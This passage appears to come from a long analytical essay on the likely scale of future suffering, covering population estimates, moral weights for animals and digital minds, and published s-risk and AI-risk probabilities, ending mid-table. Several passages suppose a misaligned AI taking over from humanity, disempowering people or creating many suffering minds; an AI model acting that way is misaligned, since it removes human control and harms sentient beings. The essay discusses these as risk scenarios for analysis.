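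Muñoz Morán then calculates the benefit of lowering the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for one year. If the risk is constant, this benefit is about 700 times larger when value grows cubically than when it stays constant. If the risk falls after a dangerous period, the benefit is six million times larger, because growth adds value only if civilisation survives long enough to grow. A second dangerous period reduces the benefit by only about a fifth. Muñoz Morán also proves that the expected value of the future is finite on all these growth paths if the risk levels off above zero.

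Both models may assume too short a future for estimating suffering risks. Thorstad and Muñoz Morán assume that nothing of value follows human extinction. But as Greaves and MacAskill note, an AI that took over from humanity might settle the stars with a vast workforce of AIs that could matter morally. The future might then hold just as many sentient beings without humans. The larger the share of extinction risk that comes from AI, the less useful that risk is for estimating the size of the future population.

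### Would anyone fill the space?

Newberry also assumes that populations grow to the limit of their resources. Thorstad points out that human populations no longer do. Women now have about 2.3 children each on average, down from more than five in 1965, and many countries are well below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears have calculated that if the world average settled at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. That is several thousand times fewer than in Newberry's smallest scenario.

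Groups that have many children might eventually reverse the decline, or technology might make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, since birth rates are falling quickly even in the groups where they are highest, and washing machines and shorter working hours have not raised birth rates so far. Projecting present trends over thousands of years is also unreliable. Thorstad explicitly leaves digital minds out of this argument. They could be copied without parents, so their number depends on what their makers want and can afford.

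Settlement may also be slower than optimists suppose. The philosopher Christian Tarsney models civilisation as expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. Thorstad thinks settlers would more likely stay on a new planet for about a thousand years, until it grew crowded, before moving to the next star about five light-years away. Expansion would then be 20 times slower, and the settled region would have 1/8,000 of the volume at any given date.

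### Rivals and simulations

Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives depends on the observable universe containing no other civilisations. In the comments on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment*, one reader raises the economist Robin Hanson's theory of "grabby aliens", which holds that fast-expanding civilisations may be common. Humanity would then reach its neighbours' borders long before the limits set by physics. Another reader replies, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something", which would leave 10^55 lives. Even a civilisation confined to the Milky Way could hold 10^45 on Newberry's figures. Other civilisations therefore make little difference to whether the future could be huge, but they matter more for what settlement from Earth would change, as in Tomasik's example.

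The numbers could be much lower still if people already live in a computer simulation. If advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their past, most people who seem to live in the early 21st century may be inside one. Whoever runs it would have a reason to stop before the population explodes, because simulating so many more lives would take far more computing. On the figures in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, a planet-sized computer could reproduce every human mind in history in about a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need ten million years to run 10^30 further lives.

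The possibility that we live in a simulation that will end soon reduces the expected number of future lives, and the reduction may grow with the size of the future. If a civilisation of N lives devotes a millionth of its computing power to simulating early human history, and each simulation contains 10^11 lives, there will be N/10^17 simulated histories for the one real history. The chance of living in the real one is then about 10^17/N. Multiplying this by N gives an expected 10^17 lives, however large N is. A fixed discount would have much less effect. Someone who is 99% sure of living in such a simulation, whatever the size of the future, would divide the expected population by 100, which barely matters next to 10^30.

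That limit holds only for someone who is sure that large civilisations run such simulations. Such civilisations might find the simulations pointless or forbid them as cruel. If someone gives a 10% probability to a future of 10^30 lives in which nobody simulates the past, the expected number rises back to 10^29.

### The mean and the typical future

Each of these arguments shows that the future will probably hold relatively few sentient beings, and each reply is that a slight chance of a very large number keeps the average high. The replies are correct about the average, but the average is a poor guide to how many beings there will probably be.

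Suppose someone gives a 90% chance to humanity staying on Earth, 9% to it settling the Solar System, 0.9% to the Milky Way and 0.1% to other galaxies, and leaves out digital minds. Newberry's published estimates for each scenario then give a mean of 10^42 lives and a median of 10^14. Under these assumptions, there is a 99.9% chance that the true number will be far below the mean. Lowering the chance of reaching other galaxies from 0.1% to 0.01% would cut the mean tenfold but would not change the median.

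The Doomsday Argument, which Newberry discusses as an objection, shows how far apart the mean and median number of future people can be. If everyone who will ever live were lined up in order of birth, a person with no other information would have an even chance of being in the second half. About 100 billion people have been born, so there is an even chance that at most another 100 billion will follow. By the same reasoning, the chance that the total will be more than k times the number born so far is 1/k. This chance falls so slowly as k grows that the mean number of future births is infinite, although the median is only 100 billion. Newberry does not accept the argument as a limit on the future. Its soundness is contested, and some philosophers think that the fact that a person exists at all is evidence for a large population, which would exactly cancel the argument. At most it gives a starting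 estimate, to be adjusted for what is known about technology and risk.

Expected suffering is an average, so calculating it requires the mean population. But multiplying that mean by the share of time that beings typically spend suffering would be a mistake unless the share were the same in large and small futures. Nearly all the expected population comes from the largest scenario, so the estimate depends mainly on the share of time beings spend suffering in that scenario, about which the least is known.

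### What the counts leave out

Newberry and Bostrom count humans and their successors. If space settlers brought ecosystems with them, the number of sentient beings could be much higher. Bostrom reaches his figure of 10^35 biological lives by assuming a billion people on each habitable planet. If each planet also had as many land arthropods as Earth, there would be ten billion arthropods for every person.

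Digital minds may be hard to count because they may not be separate individuals. One commenter on *Nick Bostrom how big is the cosmic endowment* suggests that future societies might resemble swarms, in which no individual has a clear identity or can suffer separately from the rest. It would then be unclear what counts as one human-life-equivalent, and therefore how many there would be.

None of these figures measures how well the beings would live. Greaves and MacAskill assume that lives are on average clearly good, and Bostrom asks readers to imagine that the emulated people live "rich and happy lives". Bostrom's figure of 10^58 lives does not depend on their happiness, because a computer would use no more energy to run the same number of miserable lives.

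## Sentience probabilities and moral weights

Adding up years of life treats a year of a mite's life as equal to a year of a human's, which few people believe. The most numerous beings, nematodes and tiny crustaceans in the past and digital minds in the future, are also the hardest to assign weights to, so the choice of weights matters a great deal.

### What goes into a moral weight

Whether a being feels anything is a question of fact. Nobody can check the answer directly, so it takes the form of a probability. A being that does feel may feel less intensely than a human, or more. Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates*, the work of a research organisation, measures this by the welfare range, the distance between the best and worst states an individual can be in. There is also an ethical question, whether equal amounts of welfare count equally no matter who has them. Unitarians think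 they do. Hierarchicalists think that some individuals' welfare, or some kinds of welfare, matters more. Multiplying the three gives an expected weight:

moral weight = probability of sentience × welfare range if sentient × moral status

If an insect has a 30% chance of sentience and a welfare range 5% as wide as a human's, its moral weight is 0.015 for a unitarian, who sets its moral status at 1. For a hierarchicalist who halves the moral status of insects, the weight is 0.0075.

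A being's moral weight depends on how bad its life can get, not on how bad it actually is. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a hen's welfare range is a tenth of a human's, and life in a cage is half as bad as a hen's life can be. If pleasure and pain are symmetrical in both species, a year in the cage is 5% as bad as a year in the worst human state. Since the moral weight already includes the welfare range, intensity in the formula for expected suffering should be measured against the animal's own worst state.

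Symmetry is a convenient assumption that may be false. If human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and hen welfare from −9 to 1, the hens' range is a tenth of the humans', but their worst pain is 18% as bad.

Nematodes are so alike that probably either nearly all of them are sentient or none is, and the same goes for a billion digital minds of one design. A 7% probability of nematode sentience is therefore a 7% chance that nearly all of them are sentient, not an estimate of the share that are. Weighting each nematode by 7% gives a correct average over the two possibilities, but the actual total almost certainly differs from that average.

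### Neuron counts and welfare ranges

The simplest way to estimate an animal's moral weight is to divide its number of neurons by a human's. Shriver's *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight* gives three reasons to use this method: neurons can be counted, their number correlates to some extent with cognitive abilities that may matter morally, and using them is better than ignoring animals altogether. Some people take the square root of the ratio instead, which suits the view that an animal with a hundredth of a human's neurons feels more than a hundredth as much.

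Rethink Priorities' *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn’t Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* argues that no straightforward evidence links differences in neuron counts to the capacities that matter for welfare. It recommends combining neuron counts with other measures.

The organisation's own estimates start from a review of the scientific literature on 11 farmed species, looking for more than 100 traits that might indicate how strongly an animal can feel. One is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward. Fischer (2024), in *Weighing animal welfare*, reports on the whole project, which took 20 months. Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the evidence became numbers:

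- Each trait gets a probability. "Likely yes" means 75% to 100%, "lean no" means 25% to 50%, and "unknown" means zero.
- A computer draws each trait as present or absent 10,000 times and adds up the results, counting the most relevant traits five times.
- It divides the animal's score by a human's, on the assumption that humans have every trait. Eight models do this in different ways. One of them cubes the scores first.
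- The result is adjusted for the possibility that some species experience time faster than others, then multiplied by the probability of sentience.
- A ninth model uses neuron counts alone, and all nine get equal weight.

The probability of sentience comes from a similar exercise that compares what each animal can do with what humans can do unconsciously. If people can learn something without being aware of it, a fly's ability to learn it is weak evidence that the fly is sentient.

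| Species | Mean chance of sentience | Neurons relative to a human | Square root | Median welfare range | Mean welfare range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 93% | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Chickens | 88% | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Carp | 45% | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Bees | 47% | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Black soldier flies | 29% | 0.000004 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
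| Silkworms | 8% | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The welfare ranges in the table already include the probability of sentience. Calculating expected suffering requires the mean welfare range, which for silkworms is 18 times the median. The neuron ratio for bees corrects Duffy's printed figure, which is about ten times too low for an animal with a million neurons.

All these numbers are very uncertain. The 90% range for chickens runs from 0.002 to 0.86, and the range for shrimp runs from nearly zero to slightly above the human value. Rethink Priorities calls its estimates placeholders. Counting unknown traits as absent makes the estimates too low for little-studied animals, while the shortage of published negative results probably makes them too high. They are also based on hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter for welfare, though the organisation thinks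 dropping this assumption would cut the animal estimates by about two-thirds at most.

The method makes very small weights unlikely. An animal with a third of the traits scores a third, or 1/27 after cubing, and a checklist of a hundred traits will not easily produce a weight of a millionth. Giving the neuron model one-ninth of the weight hardly changes the mean, which falls from 0.37 to 0.33 for chickens. The mean for black soldier flies would fall to about twice their neuron ratio only if someone were more than 99.99% sure that neuron counts are the right measure.

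### How the weights change the sign of the future

In 2018 Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled what would happen if a civilisation like today's spread through space with its farmed and wild animals. They left out digital minds. Expected welfare was positive when they weighted each being by its neuron count, because happy humans dominated the total, but negative when they used the square root of that count, because suffering wild animals then dominated.

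This is because weighting by the square root of neuron count gives more total weight to large numbers of small brains. One human has as many neurons as 250,000 black soldier flies, so by neuron count those flies together have the moral weight of one human. By the square root, each fly has 0.002 of a human's weight, and together they have the weight of 500 humans. Suppose that there are 10,000 such insects per person, and that the average insect is as far below neutral, relative to its own range, as the average person is above it. The future is then good if weights follow neuron count, because the insects have 0.04 of the person's weight, but bad if weights follow the square root, because they have 20 times the person's weight.

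Earth has many more insects than that. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that there are between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders per person. The lower figure is closer to the later census by Rosenberg and colleagues, and at the same neuron ratio even that many would have the moral weight of 400 humans. A positive result therefore requires fewer insects per person in space than on Earth, or insects whose lives are only slightly bad on average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect the ratio of animals to people to fall considerably. They say they have little confidence in several of the model's inputs, including the future ratio of insects to humans, the welfare of each, and the chance that people will eventually improve the lives of wild animals. Changing these inputs could flip the sign of the result again.

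The flip affects only net welfare. If insects can suffer, taking them to other planets adds to gross suffering under either weighting, though for an insect of this size the amount added differs by a factor of 500 between the two.

### Will digital minds feel anything?

Computers have no neurons to count, so estimates for digital minds rely on expert opinion and theories of consciousness. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in early 2025, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

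The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%, and the chance that someone will eventually create them at 73%. The median estimate of the chance that they would exist was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents then had to assume that the first one would be a machine learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans after five years, and as a trillion humans after ten. Some respondents expected much slower growth, and the mean time to reach a trillion was almost 500 years even without those who answered "never".

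Caviola and Saad also asked about the net welfare of all digital minds ten years after the first one is created. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as neutral, the median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4. Optimists said that developers might design minds to be happy, or that happy minds might work better. Pessimists mentioned mistreatment, designers who ignore welfare, and painful training. One in five respondents expected a negative balance, which is not the same as a 20% probability of one. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

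*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability that existing AI systems are conscious. It combined 13 views of what consciousness requires with experts' judgments on 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself. Every system started with a one in six chance of being conscious. The evidence lowered this to 8% for the leading language models of 2024 and 0.6% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and raised it to 49% for chickens and 85% for humans. For the language models, the median ranged from 2% on the view that consciousness requires similarity to living things to 57% on the view that it depends on cognitive complexity.

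Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting probability, which they chose mainly for illustration. For example, their 49% estimate for chickens is far below the 88% chance of sentience that Duffy had calculated earlier for the same organisation, largely because Duffy started from a higher probability, 82%. The evidence raised the odds about fivefold in Shiller and colleagues' model and less than twofold in Duffy's.

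Legg (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, combines theories with evidence in another way and estimates the probability that current language models are conscious at anywhere from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. Consciousness might depend on a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its relation to an environment, or whether it is a living organism. Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), in *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, argue that evidence from neuroscience counts against the view that intelligence is enough for subjective experience. Legg, however, finds that general intelligence requires many of the features that indicate consciousness, so more capable systems may be stronger candidates.

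A system could be conscious without being able to suffer. For example, it could experience colours or shapes without any of its experiences being pleasant or unpleasant. Even a firm estimate of the probability that a system is conscious would therefore not give the probability that it suffers.

### Copies, fast minds and parts of minds

Digital minds would be difficult to count even if we were certain that they feel. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. The estimate covers systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything. Shiller counts these systems by the roles they play, so one model on one cluster of chips that serves as a virtual friend to a hundred people counts as a hundred minds, whereas counting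 machines or models would give one.

It is also unclear how to count exact copies of a mind. If a thousand computers run the same program through the same painful episode, there might be a thousand pains, or a single pain realised in a thousand places. Bostrom's and Newberry's population estimates include every mind that the available energy could run, so they would be far too high on the second view if most future minds were exact duplicates. Copies that go on to have different experiences don't raise this problem.

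The length of a fast mind's life can be measured in experienced time or clock time. Bostrom allows 10^27 operations for a life of 100 years. A computer running that mind a thousand times faster would give it a century of experience in about five weeks. Measured in clock time, a future full of such minds would contain a thousandth as many individual-years as Bostrom's total implies. Caviola and Saad note that if welfare depends on clock time, running faster does not increase a mind's capacity for welfare. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen considers the objection that if experience consisted of separate frames with no duration, measuring by clock time would give a painful frame no weight, even though somebody felt it.

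It may also be unclear where one mind ends and another begins. Tomasik's suffering sub-programs would be minds within a larger system, while one of Caviola and Saad's respondents suggested that all the computers in a data centre might instead share a single experience. These boundaries don't affect the total moral weight if weight is proportional to the amount of computation, but if it is proportional to the square root of computation, dividing one large mind into a million equal parts multiplies the total by a thousand. Rethink Priorities is not convinced by arguments that a single human or animal contains several subjects of experience.

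Some digital minds might have a much greater capacity for welfare than any human, because they feel more intensely or have more experiences in the same time. Caviola and Saad asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common answer was zero.

### Weighing past suffering

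Weights allow a better comparison of past and future suffering. The table below multiplies the years lived by each group of animals by the weight of a better-studied species. Chickens stand in for mammals and birds, carp for fish, black soldier flies for land arthropods and shrimp for marine ones. The neuron weight for nematodes is based on *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. *C. elegans* has no published welfare range, so the last column uses the silkworm's for nematodes.

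| Group | Years lived | Weighted by neurons | Weighted by square root | Weighted by mean welfare range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^12 |
| Mammals and birds | 10^20 | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^19 |
| Fish | 5 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^21 | 9 × 10^22 |
| Land arthropods | 4 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Marine arthropods | 5 × 10^28 | 5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^25 | 10^28 |
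| Nematodes | 5 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Total | 5.5 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^22 | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^28 |
| Share of a future with 10^30 lives | 1 in 180 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 5,000 |

Newberry's expected future of 10^30 lives, at 100 years each, amounts to 10^32 human-years. If past animals suffered every moment of their lives, one in 1.5 billion of those years would have to be spent in equally bad suffering to match the neuron-weighted suffering of the past. If they suffered a tenth of the time, one year in 15 billion would be enough. Most mites and copepods are also much smaller than the flies and shrimp that represent them here. If they have a tenth as many neurons as those animals, the share falls from one in 1.5 billion to about one in 12 billion, even if past animals suffered constantly.

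A smaller settlement could also exceed the past on this measure. A population of 10^20 that lasted a million years would live fewer years than land arthropods have, but about 1,500 times the neuron-weighted total for all animals. But if humanity stayed on Earth, Newberry's 10^14 future people would live only 10^16 years, less than a millionth of that total, so their own suffering could not match the past on this measure, however bad their lives were.

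### The two-envelope problem

The required share varies from one in 5,000 to one in 1.5 billion, depending on how the animals are weighted. For someone unsure which weights are right, the average across them depends on whose welfare is used as the unit.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken has 0.0024 times the moral weight of a human, as its neuron count implies, and a 50% chance that it has 0.33 times. The average is about 0.17, which makes one human worth about six chickens. But if we instead average the number of chickens one human is worth, which is either about 410 or 3, we get about 207, so a chicken has only about 0.005 times the moral weight of a human. If someone can spare either one human or 50 chickens a year that is equally bad relative to what each can feel, sparing the chickens is better under the first average, but sparing the human is better under the second.

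The name comes from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever envelope a person picks, the other seems equally likely to hold double or half the amount, so switching appears to bring an average gain of 25%. But the same reasoning would then justify switching back. In both problems, the error is to treat a unit as fixed when its value may differ between the possibilities.

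The effect is greater when the possible weights differ more. If a black soldier fly is equally likely to weigh 0.000004 or 0.05 of a human, its average weight in human units is 0.025. In fly units, a human's average weight is about 125,000 flies, which makes a fly worth 0.000008 of a human, about 3,000 times less. The possibility that gives the larger number largely determines each average.

One argument for using human units is that people know their own pain directly, so learning how many neurons a fly has should not change how bad they think a toothache is. But people can know what a toothache feels like without knowing how bad it is on a scale that includes flies. If more neurons produce more feeling, learning that flies have few neurons might mean that human pain is greater than people thought, rather than that fly pain is smaller. Where the uncertainty is about ethics, for example between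 unitarianism and hierarchicalism, there may be no common unit.

Measuring moral weight in animal units raises a separate problem when the animal might not be sentient. If chickens feel nothing, one human is worth infinitely many of them, so any chance of this makes the average infinite too. Estimates in animal units therefore have to average only over the possibilities in which the animal is sentient, and account for uncertainty about sentience separately.

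The mean welfare ranges in the table are averages in human units, so neuron counts, with one-ninth of the weight, hardly affect them. If the animals are sentient, averaging the same nine models in units of each animal's own welfare would give weights of about nine times the neuron ratio, because the neuron model would dominate the average. The share of a 10^30-life future that would have to suffer to match past suffering would then fall from one in 5,000 to about one in 160 million.

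## Published probabilities and what each one refers to

Population sizes and moral weights help to estimate how much suffering a scenario would contain, but expected suffering also depends on how probable the scenario is. Only a handful of people have published probability estimates, and few of them were estimating the probability of the same thing.

Tomasik gives one of the few numerical estimates, a chance of about 70% that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduces. Pablo Stafforini, a classical utilitarian (someone who thinks happiness can make up for an equal amount of suffering), gave two more, which Tomasik later discussed online. Others have only compared s-risks with something else. For example, one participant in the forum discussion *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* compares them with human extinction. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*,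 scored arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good or bad.

The table below sorts these estimates by question. The percentages in the last two rows are not probabilities.

| Source | Date | Question | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | 2011, last updated 2019 | Would settlement cause more suffering than it reduces? | Humans or their descendants settle space | about 70% |
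| Stafforini | undated, later withdrawn | Would there be more suffering than before settlement? | Settlement happens | 99% |
| Stafforini | undated, later withdrawn | Would there be more suffering than happiness? | Settlement happens | 1% |
| Tomasik | undated | Would there be more suffering than happiness? | Settlement happens | slightly below 50% |
| Daniel | 2017 | Will there be severe suffering that vastly exceeds all suffering so far? | None | "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI |
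| DiGiovanni | 2023 | Will one of the worst s-risks happen? | None | "much less likely" than human extinction |
| *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* | about 2023 | Will an s-risk happen? | None | a tenth of the chance that several powerful AIs emerge and compete |
| Anthis | 2022 | Is the expected value of human expansion positive or negative? | None | negative under about 70% of scoring methods |
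| Caviola and Saad | 2025 | Will the welfare of all digital minds be negative on balance ten years after the first one? | The first is a machine learning system created by 2040 | 20% of respondents thought so |

### Tomasik and Stafforini

Much of the conflict between Stafforini's 1% and Tomasik's 70% comes from the word "net". Tomasik asked whether human settlement of space would "cause net suffering", meaning more suffering than it prevents. Stafforini took it to mean more suffering than happiness, and answered 1%. Stafforini added that if Tomasik meant an increase in suffering, that was virtually certain, and gave it 99%. Tomasik later reworded the question and also answered Stafforini's version, putting the chance of more suffering than happiness at slightly below 50% if both are measured as a typical classical utilitarian would measure them.

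The 70% and 1% estimates differ by 69 percentage points, but they are answers to different questions. On similar questions, Tomasik's and Stafforini's answers differ by 29 points on whether suffering would increase and by almost 50 on whether it would exceed happiness. Stafforini, the more optimistic of the two about the future, was more confident than Tomasik that suffering would increase.

Some of the 29-point gap may also come from wording. Stafforini compared suffering after settlement with suffering before it, while Tomasik compared a future with settlement to one without it. The answers can differ if aliens would otherwise take the same territory. In Tomasik's hypothetical example, human settlement reduces expected suffering if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 75%, although there would still be far more suffering than there is today. Someone who thought aliens were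 that likely could agree with Stafforini's 99% and still expect settlement to prevent more suffering than it caused.

The gap between estimates of whether suffering would exceed happiness seems to reflect a real disagreement. Tomasik starts from about 50% because it is unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more happiness or more suffering, while an answer of 1% requires strong reasons to expect a happy future. But Stafforini later withdrew both the 1% and the 99%, and described many of the answers given at the time as highly unstable. The two withdrawn figures are no longer anyone's stated view, though they still show how much the wording matters.

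Tomasik's 70% also applies only if humans or their descendants settle space, so if there is a 50% chance of that, the chance of settlement that increases suffering is 35%. A future in which AI takes over and settles space by itself would need a separate estimate. Tomasik also leaves out any bargains between people who want to settle space and people who want to prevent suffering. Those who want settlement might agree to stronger safeguards in return for the other group's support, which could make settlement less harmful.

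The 70% does not indicate how much suffering would be added. Tomasik once turned it into an expected value by scoring good settlement as +1 and bad settlement as −1, which gives 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. This assumes that the reduction in suffering in the good case would be as large as the increase in the bad case. If the increase were ten times as large as the reduction, the result would be −6.7. Tomasik similarly argues that a few extreme futures may dominate the average balance of happiness and suffering, and that very good ones are plausibly more likely than very bad ones. The average future could therefore be good even if the chance that suffering exceeds happiness were close to 50%.

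### Comparisons with extinction

Daniel's comparison gives a number only when combined with an estimate of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. In Aird's (2020) database of such estimates, the median answer from participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks was a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause extinction by 2100. If "not much more unlikely" means at least half as likely, the chance of an s-risk would be at least 2.5%. But Aird also lists estimates of existential catastrophe from AI as low as 0.05% and as high as 50%. The same comparison would then give a minimum of 0.025% or 25%.

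DiGiovanni and Daniel both wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which was called the Foundational Research Institute when Daniel spoke. Their claims seem to conflict but are compatible, because they compare different risks. DiGiovanni compares the worst s-risks with extinction from any cause, while Daniel compares s-risks in general with extinction caused by AI. Someone could agree with both by putting the chance of an s-risk at 4%, of one of the worst s-risks at 0.1%, of extinction caused by AI at 5%, and of extinction from any cause at 8%.

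A more specific figure, that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction, also circulates in forum debates. In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell*, a participant says other people give this figure as a reason for not working on s-risks. The participant's own "wild guess" is that s-risks are a tenth as likely as a multipolar takeoff, in which AI advances rapidly and leaves several powerful systems competing with one another. Another participant replies that this estimate feels high.

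The two versions can give very different results. For someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and a multipolar takeoff a 50% chance, a tenth of the first is 0.5% and a tenth of the second is 5%. Even the comparison with extinction alone varies with the extinction estimate used. Participants at the 2008 conference put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 19%, which would make the chance of an s-risk 1.9%. According to Aird, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median of 1% in July 2019, which would make it 0.1%.

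Organisations that work on s-risks tend to describe the probability in words. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann co-founded, calls it "not negligible", a description that fits both 0.1% and 50%.

### Anthis's scores

Anthis lists six arguments that human survival and expansion into space would have positive expected value, six that the expected value would be negative, and 11 that could count either way. The positive arguments include humanity's success in reducing violence, disease and poverty, and the negative ones include its record of harming people and animals. Anthis gave each argument a positive or negative score based on its strength, then combined the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive.

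These percentages describe how often different methods of combining the scores gave each result, so the 70% figure does not mean there is a 70% chance that the future will be bad. Suppose there is one argument in favour, with a score of 8, and three against, with a score of 3 each. Simple addition gives 8 − 9 = −1, a weakly negative result. If each extra point instead doubles an argument's strength, the argument in favour has a strength of 2^8, or 256, and the three against have a combined strength of 3 × 2^3, or 24, so the result is strongly positive. With these two methods, the result is negative half the time. Adding a third method that counts the arguments on each side would make it negative two-thirds of the time, without any new evidence about the future.

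Anthis was also estimating an expected value, which is an average over possible futures. If there were a 99% chance of a future worth +1 and a 1% chance of one worth −1,000, the expected value would be about −9, but the future would almost certainly be good. So even a genuine 70% credence that the expected value is negative would not be a 70% credence that the future will be bad.

The scores are subjective, and many of the arguments overlap. Anthis tried to avoid counting the same evidence twice by dividing it among the arguments according to a rough sense of fit. He advised readers to take all such estimates "with golf balls of salt", and concluded only that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive.

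### What surveys of AI risk ask

Many more people have estimated the risk of human extinction or existential catastrophe than the probability of suffering risks. None of the estimates in the May 2020 version of Aird's database is specifically about suffering. Some are about extinction and others about existential catastrophe in general, which includes both a future full of misery and a comfortable civilisation that only ever achieves a small part of its potential.

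Others estimate how much a risk reduces the expected value of the future. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, put the reduction from failing to align AI with human intentions at about 10%, though he warned that "if you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers". If a successful future is worth 1, a 10% chance of an empty universe, worth 0, would reduce the expected value to 0.9. A 5% chance of a future worth −1, one as bad as the successful future is good, would have the same effect. The 10% figure could therefore reflect no risk of suffering or a substantial risk of a terrible future.

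Forecasters have often asked about deaths. The Metaculus question was whether there would be no living humans on Earth at the start of 2100. In an exercise by the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024), one set of estimates included a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years. The chance that AI would cause a million deaths was 70% if superintelligence arrived and 20% if it did not, or about 40% overall. A million deaths would be far too small a catastrophe to count as an s-risk, and an s-risk among digital minds might not kill anyone.

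In two older surveys in Aird's database, AI experts gave probabilities for the long-run effect of human-level AI on humanity. The average probability of an "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" effect was 18% in the survey published in 2016. In the 2017 survey, the figure for "extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" was 5%. Both questions were about the effect on humanity, so an AI that made everyone rich by running trillions of suffering programs might well have counted as extremely good.

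Two surveys of people working on AI risk in 2021 used broader questions. One went to about 117 people, of whom 44 replied. It asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be drastically lower than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean about 40%. One respondent found the question confusing because it could refer to either a wonderful future that might have been better still or a future of very negative value. The respondent answered 20% as a compromise, but would have given a lower figure for the terrible future alone.

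The other survey asked 75 people about the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median was only 10% and the mean 23%, even though the question also covered the misuse of AI. These estimates may be lower because the list of answers had 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. The mix of respondents may also have mattered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, employed about 19% of those who gave an affiliation in the first survey but only 2% in the second. In the first survey, its staff gave a mean of 80%, compared with 28% for respondents from other named organisations. A survey on s-risks would probably be even more sensitive to who took part, because so few people work on the subject.

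In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The mean was 34.1% and the median 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers had invited people who already worked on these risks, so the group was probably more worried than AI researchers in general. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

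In these surveys, only Caviola and Saad asked about anything close to suffering, and they did not ask for a probability. The 20% in the table is the share of respondents who expected a negative balance. If every respondent had expected a positive balance but thought there was a 30% chance of a negative one, that share would have been zero.

A positive balance would not rule out astronomical suffering either. The median respondent expected digital minds to have the welfare capacity of a trillion humans after ten years. If those minds spent 1% of their time suffering, that would be equivalent to ten billion humans suffering at any given moment, more than are alive today. The survey also excluded minds with much less capacity for welfare than a human, and these may include most of the suffering sub-programs that worry Tomasik.

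### Why p(doom) does not give the probability of an s-risk

People who work on AI often call their credence in an AI catastrophe their "p(doom)". It usually refers to human extinction or a permanent loss of control, as in the 2026 survey. Converting it into the probability of an s-risk requires two further estimates:

P(s-risk) = d × a + (1 − d) × b

- d is p(doom).
- a is the probability of an s-risk if doom happens.
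- b is the probability of an s-risk if doom does not happen.

The 2026 survey asked for d but not for a or b. Without them, a p(doom) of 25% is compatible with any probability of an s-risk from 0% to 100%. The value of a depends partly on what happens after the catastrophe. If an engineered disease killed everyone, there might be nobody left to settle space, whereas an AI that took over might create vast numbers of other minds. The value of b is above zero because people who remain in control could still spread wild animals to other planets, mistreat digital minds or live under a cruel dictator.

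As an invented example, suppose two people both have a p(doom) of 25%. One expects an AI takeover to leave a universe with almost no sentient beings, and sets a at 1% and b at 2%. The other expects a misaligned AI to create many suffering minds, and sets a at 60% and b at 20%.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
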